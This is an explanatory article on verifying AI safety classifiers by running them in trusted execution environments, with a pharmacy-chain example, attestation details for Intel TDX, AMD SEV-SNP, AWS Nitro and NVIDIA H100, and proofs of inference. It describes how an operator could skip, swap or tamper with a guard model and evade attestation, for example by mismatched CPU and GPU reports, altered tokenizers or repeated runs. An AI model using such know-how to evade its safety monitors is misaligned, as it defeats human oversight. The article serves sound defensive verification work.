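# Running safety classifiers in trusted execution environments to prove which model gave a verdict

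## The claim to be checked and the parties involved

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that reads a text, or an action that an AI agent is about to take, and labels it, for example as safe or unsafe. Companies that offer chat assistants tell their customers that they run such classifiers on users' messages and the assistant's answers. Customers generally cannot check this, because the classifier runs on a server they cannot inspect. One remedy is to run the classifier inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, and to have the hardware sign a statement of what the company loaded there. Anyone who trusts the hardware can then link a verdict to a particular set of model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves.

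Suppose a company runs a chat assistant for a pharmacy chain. It tells the chain that an open guard model (one whose weights anyone can download) with 8 billion parameters reviewed and passed every reply before a customer saw it. The chain sees the replies and may also get a log that marks each one "safe", but the company could have produced that log with a one-line script, without running a guard model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same threat, in which a negligent or malicious developer advertises a public guardrail and then skips it or runs a changed version.

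The company in this case is the operator, which runs the classifier and might misreport what it ran. The pharmacy chain is the relying party, which wants to check a review verdict. A review verdict is the label, with any score or category, that the classifier gave for one reply.

### What the classifier takes in and gives out

Guards of this size are easy to find. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's safeguards), uses five 8-billion-parameter guards as baselines, including Llama Guard 3 8B, Granite Guardian 4.1 8B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. Most such guards are language models that developers have retrained to judge text, and they take the rules as input along with the content. *Llama Guard* (2023), an early example, took its list of forbidden categories from the prompt, so an operator could change the policy without retraining the model.

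*Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a guard with 3 billion parameters, gives the clearest account of the steps. The model receives an instruction that sets how strict to be, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content itself. It reads all of this once and produces a raw number for the answer "yes" and another for the answer "no". The software around it turns the two into a score between 0 and 1:

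$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the raw numbers are 1 for "yes" and 2 for "no", the score is about 0.27. Shieldstral's threshold is 0.5, so this reply passes. With a threshold of 0.2, the same model would have flagged it.

Other guards write their answer out as words. The model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe and names a category of harm. The operator then chooses between strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode, which counts them as safe. Which mode scores higher depends on the benchmark. On Aegis, an English benchmark of user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 score (a measure out of 100 that combines missed harms and false alarms) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, another such benchmark, it scores 68.9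 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Some newer guards give a series of scores instead of a single answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a model that outputs a new probability of "unsafe" after every token, or word fragment, of the reply, so that an operator can cut the reply off partway through.

The claim "this model passed this reply" covers the model's weights, the policy text, the threshold or mode, and the few lines of code that turn the model's output into a label. In Granite Guardian, for example, "yes" means unsafe, and a carelessly written script could easily label the reply safe.

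### Why an operator might run something else

Model substitution means running a different or altered model in place of the one claimed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it for commercial language-model services, where the provider advertises one model and answers with another. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant (one trained further), or a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. The obvious motive is money, but Cai and colleagues also mention load balancing, where a busy provider sends some requests to whatever variant has room, perhaps with no intent to deceive.

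An operator can also save by swapping in a smaller guard model. Qwen3Guard comes in versions with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, which take up 16 and 1.2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Their average F1 scores on English prompts are 90.0 and 88.1, taking the better of the two modes on each benchmark. A pharmacy chain reading through its transcripts would never notice a difference of about two points. It would have a better chance of noticing a switch from strict to loose mode, which costs the operator nothing and leaves the advertised weights in place.

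An operator could also drop the guard, which saves both time and money. When Jin and colleagues measured a deployment without a TEE, Llama Guard 3 took 421 milliseconds on average, while producing the reply took roughly 2,050. An operator also has a motive that a seller of chat models lacks. Each reply the guard blocks leaves a customer without an answer, so a guard tuned to block less often makes the product look better.

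The operator may cheat on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) models a dishonest service that sends each request to a cheaper model with a fixed probability. It notes that a low probability is both the economically relevant case and the hard one for an auditor, since most answers are still genuine. Cai and colleagues add that a provider might recognise test questions and use the real model only for those.

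The best evidence of how often this happens concerns chat models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5, and found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (a reseller's offer of one named model) at three of these services by fingerprinting, which means guessing the model from its answers to chosen questions. Eleven of the 24 failed. Two services that sold GPT-5 returned answers whose fingerprint was closest to GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model runs behind an endpoint, but not proof, and that it establishes nothing about intent. When they tried the method on servers whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases.

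That rate should not be applied to guard operators, because the audit included no guards, and individuals without a transparent identity, rather than companies under contract to a client, ran 15 of the 17 services. The audit does show that some sellers of named models probably swap them when buyers cannot see which model is running. A guard's output also gives the buyer less evidence of which model produced it, since a chat answer runs to hundreds of words and has stylistic habits, while a guard's verdict may be the single word "safe".

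Honest parties can also disagree about what counts as the same model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared commercial providers that served nominally identical models at different declared precision. It could tell the endpoints apart from their visible text, and did so perfectly for one large Qwen model. Provider and precision varied together, so either could explain the difference. A contract that names only "the 8B guard" doesn't settle whether such variants count as the same model.

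### Who is involved, and who is asking

The operator is the main suspect, but the proof passes through other hands.

| Party | In the pharmacy case | What it could misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs the assistant and the guard | Which weights, policy or threshold it used; whether a guard ran; which reply a verdict belongs to |
| Relying party | The pharmacy chain, or an auditor or regulator | In a dispute, which reply it received and whether a verdict came with it |
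| Model developer | Trained the guard and published its weights | How accurate the guard is; whether the file under an old name has changed |
| Cloud provider | Rents out the machine | What hardware the machine has; who can get into it |
| Hardware vendor | Makes the chips and controls the keys behind their signatures | Whether the isolation holds; whether a signing key has leaked |

One company can fill several of these roles. An operator that runs its own servers is also the cloud provider and can physically tamper with the machine. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is both cloud provider and hardware vendor for customers who use its in-house isolation technology. The table includes the relying party because a verifiable verdict also protects an honest operator. If a customer later presents a harmful reply and claims the guard passed it, the operator can show which text the verdict covered.

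Regulators have begun to want more than a company's word. On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026), it is the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the processes actually operate.

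Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would almost certainly not apply to the pharmacy chain's operator. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must undergo a yearly audit and publish a safety framework. The General Assembly's engrossed text, an earlier version than the one the governor signed, forbids these large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own framework. If a developer's framework commits it to using a particular classifier, someone may therefore have to establish for legal purposes that the classifier ran. Auditors can examine code, logs and staff procedures, but they would struggle to establish which weights judged a particular reply.

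### Hashes, signatures and attestation

The hardware's proof relies on two standard cryptographic tools. One is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the common SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a SHA-256 hash. The pharmacy chain could therefore check 16 gigabytes of weights by comparing 64 hexadecimal characters, and a quantized copy would not match.

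A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner of the private key computes the signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this owner signed exactly that message. The owner can also sign a false statement, so the reader still has to decide whether to believe the signer.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists three properties of a trusted execution environment (TEE). Even the core of the machine's operating system cannot access its memory, debugging tools that could watch or alter the program do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof that it runs the expected code. The proof relies on a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software or data loaded into the TEE. The hardware platform reports its measurements in a signed statement called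 a quote (AWS calls its version an attestation document). The software inside the TEE can add a little data of its own to the quote, such as a hash of the reply and the verdict.

Remote attestation is how a distant party checks a quote. In the pharmacy case, the operator starts the guard inside a TEE and sends the chain a quote along with the verdict. The chain checks the signature against the hardware vendor's public key. It then compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash it expects, which it can compute from the published software. If the two match, the operator loaded what it claimed, at least for the parts the measurement covers. Whether it covers the weights depends on how the operator built the system. Cai and colleagues describe this as shifting trust from the service provider's honesty to the hardware maker's integrity.

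### Kinds of TEE

TEEs differ mainly in how much they enclose. A process enclave, as in Intel SGX, protects part or all of one program and leaves the operating system outside. A confidential virtual machine, as with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, encloses a whole virtual computer, including its operating system. Existing software runs there with few changes, but the relying party has to account for much more code inside the boundary.

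AWS Nitro Enclaves are small virtual machines that a customer splits off from a rented AWS server. AWS's hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, isolates them, and AWS signs their attestation documents. A confidential GPU, such as NVIDIA's H100, is a graphics processor that can exchange encrypted data with a TEE on the main processor and attest to its state. An 8-billion-parameter guard that has to answer in a fraction of a second would normally run on a GPU, so the pharmacy chain's operator would most likely pair a confidential GPU with a confidential virtual machine and would have to give the chain evidence about both.

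### Secrecy and proof

Vendors sell trusted execution environments mainly as a way to keep secrets. *Confidential Inference Systems* is about hiding users' data and a model's weights from the company that hosts the model. It treats checking which workload is running partly as a means to that end, since the check lets the owner of the data or weights make sure they go to the right program.

For a safety verdict, the priorities are reversed. The guard's weights are public and the pharmacy chain already has the replies, so the chain mainly needs proof of what ran, not secrecy. An operator may well want to hide customers' sensitive questions about their medicines from its cloud provider, but the verdict can be checked whether or not it does. Some secrecy is still useful to the operator. Jin and colleagues designed their system so that a developer can prove that the guardrail ran without revealing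 the private instructions of the agent it supervises.

If the software inside the TEE signs verdicts with its own key, that key must stay secret. An operator who could copy it out of the TEE could sign any verdict on any machine, and the signatures would look exactly like the guard's.

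## How the hardware reports what software is running

Suppose the pharmacy chain's operator starts its guard on a server with an NVIDIA H100 and an Intel processor that supports Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The server's hypervisor creates the confidential virtual machine and can shut it down, but cannot access its contents. The TDX module, an Intel-signed program that runs in a protected mode of the processor, isolates the virtual machine from the hypervisor. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), only this module and the virtual machine itself may read or write the virtual machine's private memory.

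### From launch to signed quote

While the hypervisor creates the virtual machine, the TDX module hashes the initial contents of the machine's memory. The resulting 48-byte SHA-384 hash is the launch measurement, which Intel calls MRTD, and nothing can change it while the virtual machine exists. It usually covers only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the operating system.

Everything that starts after the firmware goes into four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. Software inside the virtual machine can add to them but cannot overwrite them. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) gives the rule for adding an item, in which the two bars mean joining two strings end to end:

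$$\text{RTMR}_{\text{new}} = \text{SHA-384}(\text{RTMR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{data})$$

Suppose the firmware adds a hash of the operating system's kernel to an empty register, then a hash of the kernel's start-up options, and only then starts the kernel. The final value depends on both items and their order. An operator who boots an altered kernel would have to break SHA-384 to find a later input that brings the register back to the expected value. The method works only if each stage records the next one before handing over control. The firmware has no earlier stage to record it, so the TDX module measures it from outside.

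An outsider can compute some of these values in advance. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security firm CENSUS tested a TDX virtual machine with an H100 on Google Cloud. CENSUS built a boot image from a public Ubuntu release, calculated the expected register values, and matched RTMR1 exactly. It did not compute RTMR0, which it found harder to reproduce because the value varies with events during start-up. A 16-gigabyte file of guard weights that loads from disk after boot appears in none of the registers unless a measured program hashes it.

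Once the guard is running, its software requests a report from the TDX module and supplies 64 bytes of its choice, called the report data. This field can hold two SHA-256 hashes, and anything longer than 64 bytes has to be hashed first. The processor combines the report data with the measurements and computes a message authentication code over them, a short tag that only a holder of the same secret key can compute or check. This key never leaves the processor, so other protected software on the same server can rely on the report, but the pharmacy chain has no way to check it.

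The hypervisor passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small SGX enclave that Intel wrote and that runs outside the virtual machine. The quoting enclave checks the report's authentication code, which exposes any change the hypervisor made on the way, and then signs the contents to produce the quote, which can be checked against the chain. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for proving how someone trained or ran a language model, describes this step on the same pairing of TDX and H100.

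The quoting enclave generated its own signing key, the attestation key, so the chain cannot yet verify that the key is genuine. A second Intel enclave on the server certifies the attestation key by signing a statement that contains the key's hash. That enclave signs with the provisioning certification key (PCK), which is specific to the processor. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK, and an intermediate Intel authority links it to Intel's root certificate. The chain can then check each signature from the quote to the root.

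CENSUS writes that only Intel has access to the private half of the PCK. But according to Intel's developer guide for its attestation software, the enclave on the server signs with that key, and Intel is the better authority on its own design. The difference matters for physical attacks because, in Intel's account, a key that can certify other keys is inside a server the operator may own.

This part of the design may change. Intel lists a draft specification, last updated in February 2026, for a TDX module extension that handles quoting. In May, Xu (2026) posted Linux patches for it, titled *Enable TDX Module Extensions and DICE-based TDX Quoting*, and asked only for an initial review.

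The finished quote contains the following fields, among others.

| Field | Contents | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MRSEAM and security version numbers | Hash of the TDX module; versions of the module and other Intel components | The processor and Intel's loader |
| MRTD | Hash of the virtual machine's initial memory, usually its firmware | The TDX module, at launch |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Running hashes of what started afterwards | Software inside the virtual machine, which can only add |
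| Attributes | Settings of the virtual machine, including whether debugging is on | The hypervisor's choice at launch |
| Report data | 64 free bytes | Software inside the virtual machine |
| Signature and certificates | The attestation key's signature and the chain to Intel | The quoting enclave and Intel |

### The GPU's own report

An 8-billion-parameter guard does nearly all its arithmetic on the GPU, which none of these fields describes. NVIDIA has published few details of how the H100 proves its own state. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of the process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and the GPU and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. Some of it remains unclear, including which processor inside the chip performs attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different ones.

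NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware. It then combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of certain firmware to derive an attestation key, so a change to that firmware would change the key. The identity key signs a certificate for this attestation key. The full chain has five certificates, from the attestation key's certificate to NVIDIA's root certificate.

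The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine also opens a session with the GPU under SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard that lets a computer and a device authenticate each other and agree on keys. The driver and the GPU agree on one master secret and derive the working keys from it. Gu and colleagues and CENSUS both count 44 working keys on an H100. These keys protect the commands and data that cross the PCIe bus, which connects the processor to the GPU and which the host can monitor and tamper with. Gu and colleagues found weaknesses on several of the paths this traffic takes, including unprotected synchronization signals and a timing pattern that could reveal the size of a transfer. On the path to the GPU's control processor, the encryption covers the contents of the driver's commands but leaves most of their metadata readable. A hostile host could change this metadata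 to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which may partly undermine the integrity of what runs.

The GPU's attestation report contains the versions of the driver and of the GPU's boot firmware, along with 64 records, each with a hash of firmware or configuration. A verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference manifests for those two versions, which are signed lists of the hashes that NVIDIA considers correct. It checks the signatures on the manifests and then compares each record with them. If all the records match, software in the virtual machine can switch the GPU into its "ready" state. CENSUS found that no workload would run before this switch, and that the state does not appear in the report. The guard's weights don't appear there either, since they reach the GPU later over the encrypted link.

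### Why the two reports have to be bound together

The GPU report attests to the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip. CENSUS points out that it does not attest to the driver itself, and that a tampered driver could interfere with the SPDM session or its encryption. Evidence about the driver has to come from a CPU quote whose measurements cover the virtual machine's disk image. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential virtual machines, therefore treats the CPU as the anchor of trust for the GPU.

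If the CPU quote is the only evidence, the operator could pair a genuine confidential virtual machine with a GPU in its ordinary mode. Gu and colleagues note that a host administrator can freely read and modify the GPU's memory in this mode. The operator could let the virtual machine load and hash the correct guard weights, then change them on the GPU, and the quote would be the same.

Two valid reports also don't prove that the guard ran on a confidential GPU if they come from different servers. The operator could run the published guard image in a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary GPU on one server, and leave a confidential GPU idle on another. It could then send the pharmacy chain the quote from the first server and the GPU report from the second. Every signature would be genuine and every measurement would match, but the guard would have run its computations on a GPU that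 the operator could alter.

One remedy is to include the GPU's evidence in the CPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of rented servers in which software in each virtual machine collects the NVIDIA report and embeds it in the report data of the TDX quote. *PAL\*M* does much the same with a token from the GPU. The report data field holds only 64 bytes, too few for a report with 64 hashes, so in practice it has to hold a digest while the full report is sent alongside the quote.

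CENSUS bound the two reports through an encrypted connection instead, because Intel's combined service did not yet work on Google Cloud. The client sends a nonce, a random number used once. Software in the virtual machine creates a key pair and a certificate and puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate into the report data. After checking the quote, the client connects using that certificate and asks for the GPU's evidence. The private key exists only inside the virtual machine, so the GPU's evidence must have come through the software measured in the quote.

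Either way, the binding is only as trustworthy as that software. The quote shows that a particular program put a digest or a certificate hash into the report data, but the pharmacy chain still has to know that this program queries the GPU that runs the guard.

### AMD and AWS

AMD's SEV-SNP needs no quoting enclave because a secure processor on the same chip both measures the virtual machine and signs the report, using a key derived from a secret fused into the silicon. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) reports that SEV-SNP measures the layout of the initial memory as well as its contents. The virtual machine can request a report at any time, whereas earlier versions of SEV allowed this only at launch. The virtual machine's owner can also use an optional identity block, described in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026),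 to commit in advance to the expected measurement.

*They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild the software that runs in TEEs, notes that an SEV-SNP report has a single measurement and no counterpart to Intel's four updatable registers. A system that records later stages of the boot must therefore keep the record elsewhere, often in a virtual TPM. This is a software imitation of the security chip found in many PCs, and it has similar add-only registers.

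With AWS Nitro Enclaves, AWS's virtualization system takes the measurements and signs the attestation document. The document contains a hash of the whole enclave image and separate hashes for the kernel and the application, and the enclave can add a nonce, a public key and other data. The certificate chain ends at AWS, so the cloud provider is the root of trust. That may suit the pharmacy chain, which distrusts the operator but not AWS, but it offers no protection if AWS helps the operator cheat.

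| Platform | What the evidence covers | Who signs | Root of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Initial memory, later boot stages, the TDX module | Quoting enclave on the server | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Initial memory and its layout | Secure processor on the chip | AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Enclave image, with separate kernel and application hashes | AWS's virtualization system | AWS |
| NVIDIA H100 | GPU firmware and configuration | The GPU | NVIDIA |

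### What the relying party checks

A valid signature shows that the quote came from a genuine Intel platform, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* makes clear that Intel leaves the contents for customers to judge. In the pharmacy case the chain, or someone it trusts, would work through these checks in order:

1. Signature chain. The chain starts from its own copy of the vendor's root certificate and verifies each signature down to the quote. NVIDIA's verifier likewise substitutes a local root certificate for the one the driver supplies, since a compromised driver could supply a false one.
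2. Revocation and firmware version. Intel publishes lists of revoked certificates and, for each type of processor, the status of each firmware level. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a similar check, in which the revocation service's answer has to include a fresh nonce so that nobody can replay an old "good". A genuine chip with outdated firmware may have a known hole.
3. Debug flag. When debugging is on, the host can read and change a TDX virtual machine's memory, yet the quote's signature is as valid as ever. The GPU's evidence includes a debug status of its own.
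4. Measurements. The chain compares the hashes of the TDX module, the firmware and the later boot stages with its reference values. The GPU's records go through the same comparison against NVIDIA's manifests.
5. Freshness. The chain looks for the nonce it sent. Without one, an operator that ran the guard honestly in March could keep presenting March's quote.
6. Report data. The chain recomputes the hash of whatever the field is supposed to commit to, such as the GPU's report, a public key or a verdict, and compares. On TDX the nonce normally sits in the same 64 bytes, so a single comparison can cover this step and the freshness check.

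*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) tested several of these checks on real hardware, in a system that releases decryption keys only to software it recognises. The experiment included three normal boots and two tampered ones. In one tampered boot, a modified program still reported its old identity, and in the other, the boot parameters were different. Both failed the comparison of measurements, and the system sent them no keys. The experimenters also took two existing quotes and altered the data bound to them in 18 ways. The verifier rejected all 18 altered versions and accepted both originals.

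A strict policy rejected all six quotes because of the status of the platform's firmware. A separate audit then checked their signatures. The normal boots passed only under a policy written for the experiment. A pharmacy chain could face the same choice between rejecting an honest operator whose server is behind on updates and accepting a server with weaknesses that Intel has already announced.

### Who does the checking

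Few pharmacy chains will want to parse quotes themselves. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a framework called Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) for dividing up the work. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) summarises its roles. The attester, here the confidential virtual machine, produces signed evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence using endorsements (such as Intel's certificates) and reference values that other parties supply. The verifier then issues an attestation result, and the relying party decides what to do with it. One party can be both verifier and relying party.

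RATS describes two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the attester first gets a signed result from a verifier, then shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the attester gives raw evidence to the relying party, which sends it to a verifier for appraisal.

The AI developer Cohere uses both for Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs models inside TEEs for its customers. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that each customer runs a proxy, a small program that refuses to send data until the deployment passes attestation. The attestation route depends on the processor.

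On AMD hardware, the proxy makes a background check. It sends a nonce and gets back raw evidence along with the deployment's public encryption key. The proxy itself verifies the CPU evidence against AMD's certificates, and it has NVIDIA's attestation service appraise the GPU evidence. It compares the results with a published policy that lists the expected measurements, and confirms that the evidence covers the encryption key. Only the attested environment holds the matching private key, so a host in the middle of the connection cannot read what the customer sends.

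Intel deployments use the passport model. The deployment answers a challenge from Intel Trust Authority, an online service that appraises the evidence and issues a signed token. The proxy checks Intel's signature, the policy listed in the token and the link to the encryption key. This process doesn't use the customer's own nonce, so freshness depends on the token expiring within a few minutes.

With the background check, the customer has to trust fewer outside parties. On the AMD route, the only external verifier is NVIDIA, for the GPU, while the passport adds Intel's online service. CENSUS describes that service as an additional trust anchor and advises clients to compare the values in the token with those in the quote. Intel also offers customers SGX quotes as proof that the service ran unmodified code.

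The combined check also depends on NVIDIA's service being available. Intel Trust Authority appraises the CPU evidence itself but normally forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and Intel issues no token if NVIDIA's service fails to respond (Intel, 2026). An operator that refuses to release replies without fresh attestation would then have to hold them back during an NVIDIA outage.

Most systems avoid attesting for every request. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. The network of rented servers mentioned above repeats the check periodically because evidence from boot can become outdated. The pharmacy chain may want to check on Friday a reply that a customer received on Tuesday, but a new challenge would show only what is running on Friday. *PAL\*M* lets whoever makes the original request supply the challenge and keep the quote,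 which a third party can verify later. Tuesday's quote helps the chain only if its report data commits, directly or through a key, to the reply and the verdict.

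## Tying a verdict to specific model weights

The pharmacy chain's quote does not automatically cover files that load after boot. If the guard's weights are among them, the measurements are the same whether the operator loads the advertised guard, the 0.6-billion-parameter version, or a copy it has retrained to pass everything. Loading weights late is useful because one image can then serve many models and doesn't have to be rebuilt when a model changes. But the measured software then has to make the evidence cover the weights.

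### Three ways to cover the weights

The operator can build the weights into the image, so that changing any weight changes the measurement. On TDX, this means adding a hash of the disk to the kernel's measured start-up options, and the kernel checks the disk against that hash as it reads. Jin and colleagues put their guardrail's code and configuration inside the program that the hardware measures and load the developer's private agent afterwards, but their Llama Guard model ran behind an outside API. One drawback of building in the weights is size, because a Nitro enclave has to hold its whole runtime in memory. Another is that every new version of the guard has a new measurement, which the operator must publish and the chain must approve.

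The weights can also stay outside the image if the measured code contains their expected hash. At start-up, the code hashes the weights and stops if the hashes don't match. The quote then doesn't contain the weights' hash. A verifier finds it in the published source code and uses the measurement to check that the operator ran that code. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) similarly allows a measurement to cover either the weights or a verifiable pointer to them.

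A separate service can hold the expected hash instead. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel module that the confidential virtual machine measures at boot. The module hashes the machine-learning application once it is running and sends a signed result to a service in another TEE. If the hash satisfies the user's policy, the service releases the keys that decrypt the application's data. For a guard, such a service could withhold the verdict-signing key until the weights' hash matched, but the attestation chain would then have to include the service too.

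Alternatively, the measured code can accept any weights, hash whatever it loads, and write the hash into a runtime register or the report data. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) extends a model digest into a register this way, although its experiment used a tagged stand-in instead of hashing a real model. With this approach, one image can serve every model, and the chain receives the weights' hash directly. But the image's measurement no longer restricts which weights are loaded. An operator running the wrong guard still gets a valid quote, so the chain must compare the hash to detect the problem. If the hash is in a register, the chain also needs an ordered log of everything the software recorded there to recompute the final value.

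A hash taken at load time can also miss a swap. If the program hashes the file on disk and then reopens it to load it, an operator who controls the disk can replace the file in between. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) avoids this for inputs by hashing the copy already in protected memory, and the same method protects weights. Some software never makes a full copy and instead reads pieces of the file from disk as it needs them. For that case, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a hash that the program updates with each piece it reads and that gives the same result in any order.

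The weights also have to stay unchanged after the program hashes them. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the software that manages many cloud deployments, can normally open a command line with full privileges inside a running confidential virtual machine. Someone with that access could alter the guard in memory without changing the recorded hash. The image therefore has to exclude this kind of access, and the chain has to verify that it does.

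### What else decides a verdict

Even if the weights match, the operator can change the guard's answers in several ways. One is to alter the tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered fragments a model reads. An altered tokenizer could turn "overdose" into the fragments for "overcoat", and the genuine guard would pass the reply. The policy prompt matters just as much for guards that take their list of forbidden categories as input.

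An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original file. Duddu and He train one with about 2.1% as many parameters as its base model, and they hash the two together. This is also the right choice for a guard, because a hash of the base file alone would still match if an adapter made the guard pass everything.

Quantization causes a similar problem. A copy that the operator quantized in advance has a different hash, but a library can also quantize the published 16-bit file while loading it, after the program has hashed it. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for running models on local devices, therefore records the active quantization level next to the hash of the weights. When an operator openly uses a quantized copy, Chantasantitam and colleagues offer a way to connect it to the original. Software in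 a TEE quantizes the model and attests to the method, the settings, and the model's hashes before and after. The chain can then accept the new hash as a descendant of the published one.

The verdict of a guard that gives a score depends on the threshold, while that of a guard that writes out its answer depends on decoding settings, such as whether the software always takes the most probable next token or draws one at random. Length limits can matter too. Duddu and He use an 8-billion-parameter model as a monitor that reasons in text before it gives a verdict. It has 1,536 tokens for this and gets one shorter retry. If the software still can't find a verdict in the output, it treats the text as flagged. An operator could keep the genuine weights but treat a missing verdict as a pass and cut the limit to 50 tokens, and the monitor would then pass almost everything.

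The inference library and the GPU affect the arithmetic. Two libraries can round differently, so a score of 0.4999 on one may be 0.5001 on the other. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service whose answers anyone should be able to reproduce exactly, so each request fixes the software container, the GPU architecture, the driver, the decoding policy and the random seed. A TEE's measured image already covers the library and the driver. The operator is more likely to keep the policy and the threshold in separate files because they change more often, so those files need their own hashes.

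### A proof of inference for a classifier

Chantasantitam and colleagues define a *proof of inference*, an attestation that a particular model gave a particular response to a particular query. Here $q$ is the query, $M_{\text{tok}}$ the tokenizer, $M$ the model and $r$ the response:

$$r = M(M_{\text{tok}}(q))$$

The attested values are the hashes $h(q)$, $h(M)$, $h(M_{\text{tok}})$ and $h(r)$, together with the GPU's attestation token if a GPU did the work.

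A guard needs a policy and a threshold as well. Write $c$ for the content under review, $p$ for the policy and $t$ for the threshold. The guard computes a score $s$ and a verdict $v$:

$$s = M(M_{\text{tok}}(p, c)), \qquad v = \begin{cases} \text{unsafe} & \text{if } s \ge t \\ \text{safe} & \text{if } s < t \end{cases}$$

The evidence then has to commit to $h(c)$, $h(p)$, $h(M)$, $h(M_{\text{tok}})$, $t$, $s$, $v$ and the GPU token. The values $t$, $s$ and $v$ can appear in plaintext. Hashing a verdict would not hide it, because anyone can hash "safe" and "unsafe" and see which matches.

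In the pharmacy case, $c$ should include the customer's question, because a reply like "Yes, that's fine" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the customer asked. Chantasantitam and colleagues give a second definition for chat sessions, which adds a hash of the whole conversation so far.

Duddu and He describe an attestation for a monitor model that is close to what attesting a guard's verdict would involve. The software hashes together the monitor model, the attestation of the text it judged, and the verdict, then signs the result. The text's attestation includes the system prompt and the hash of the model that wrote the text, so a verifier can trace the verdict back to that model. Their formula has no separate entry for the monitor's own instructions, so those would have to be part of the measured image.

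### Freshness and repeated runs

In the PAL\*M protocol, the software in the virtual machine runs the requested operation and uses the report data to commit to the operation's name, the requester's challenge, and the hashes of the inputs and outputs. Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp for most operations, because the eventual verifier may not be present during the run to supply a random number.

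Chantasantitam and colleagues make an exception for inference, where the operator could run the model repeatedly and keep the result it likes. Suppose the guard draws its tokens at random and labels a borderline reply "safe" in 30% of runs. An operator who runs it five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one "safe" verdict with a genuine attestation quote. To counter this, they propose that the verifier publish expiring nonces and optionally require proofs of whole sessions, which expose the history.

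An expiring nonce stops the operator from collecting quotes over weeks, but the operator can still run the guard five times within a few minutes. Rerunning it has little benefit if the guard always picks the most probable token or reads its score from a single pass. Numbering the verdicts in sequence also helps, because the chain can detect missing numbers and require the operator to account for them.

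Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches all possible runs of a protocol for violations of stated goals. The search includes runs in which an attacker reads, alters and replays messages. They modelled four variants, which differ in whether the data fits in memory and whether the output is public. In all four, Tamarin confirmed that the signing keys stay secret and that a verifier accepts a quote only if the named image launched. It also confirmed that the quoting enclave signs only after checking the processor's authentication code, and that the inputs and output in an accepted quote belong to the same operation.

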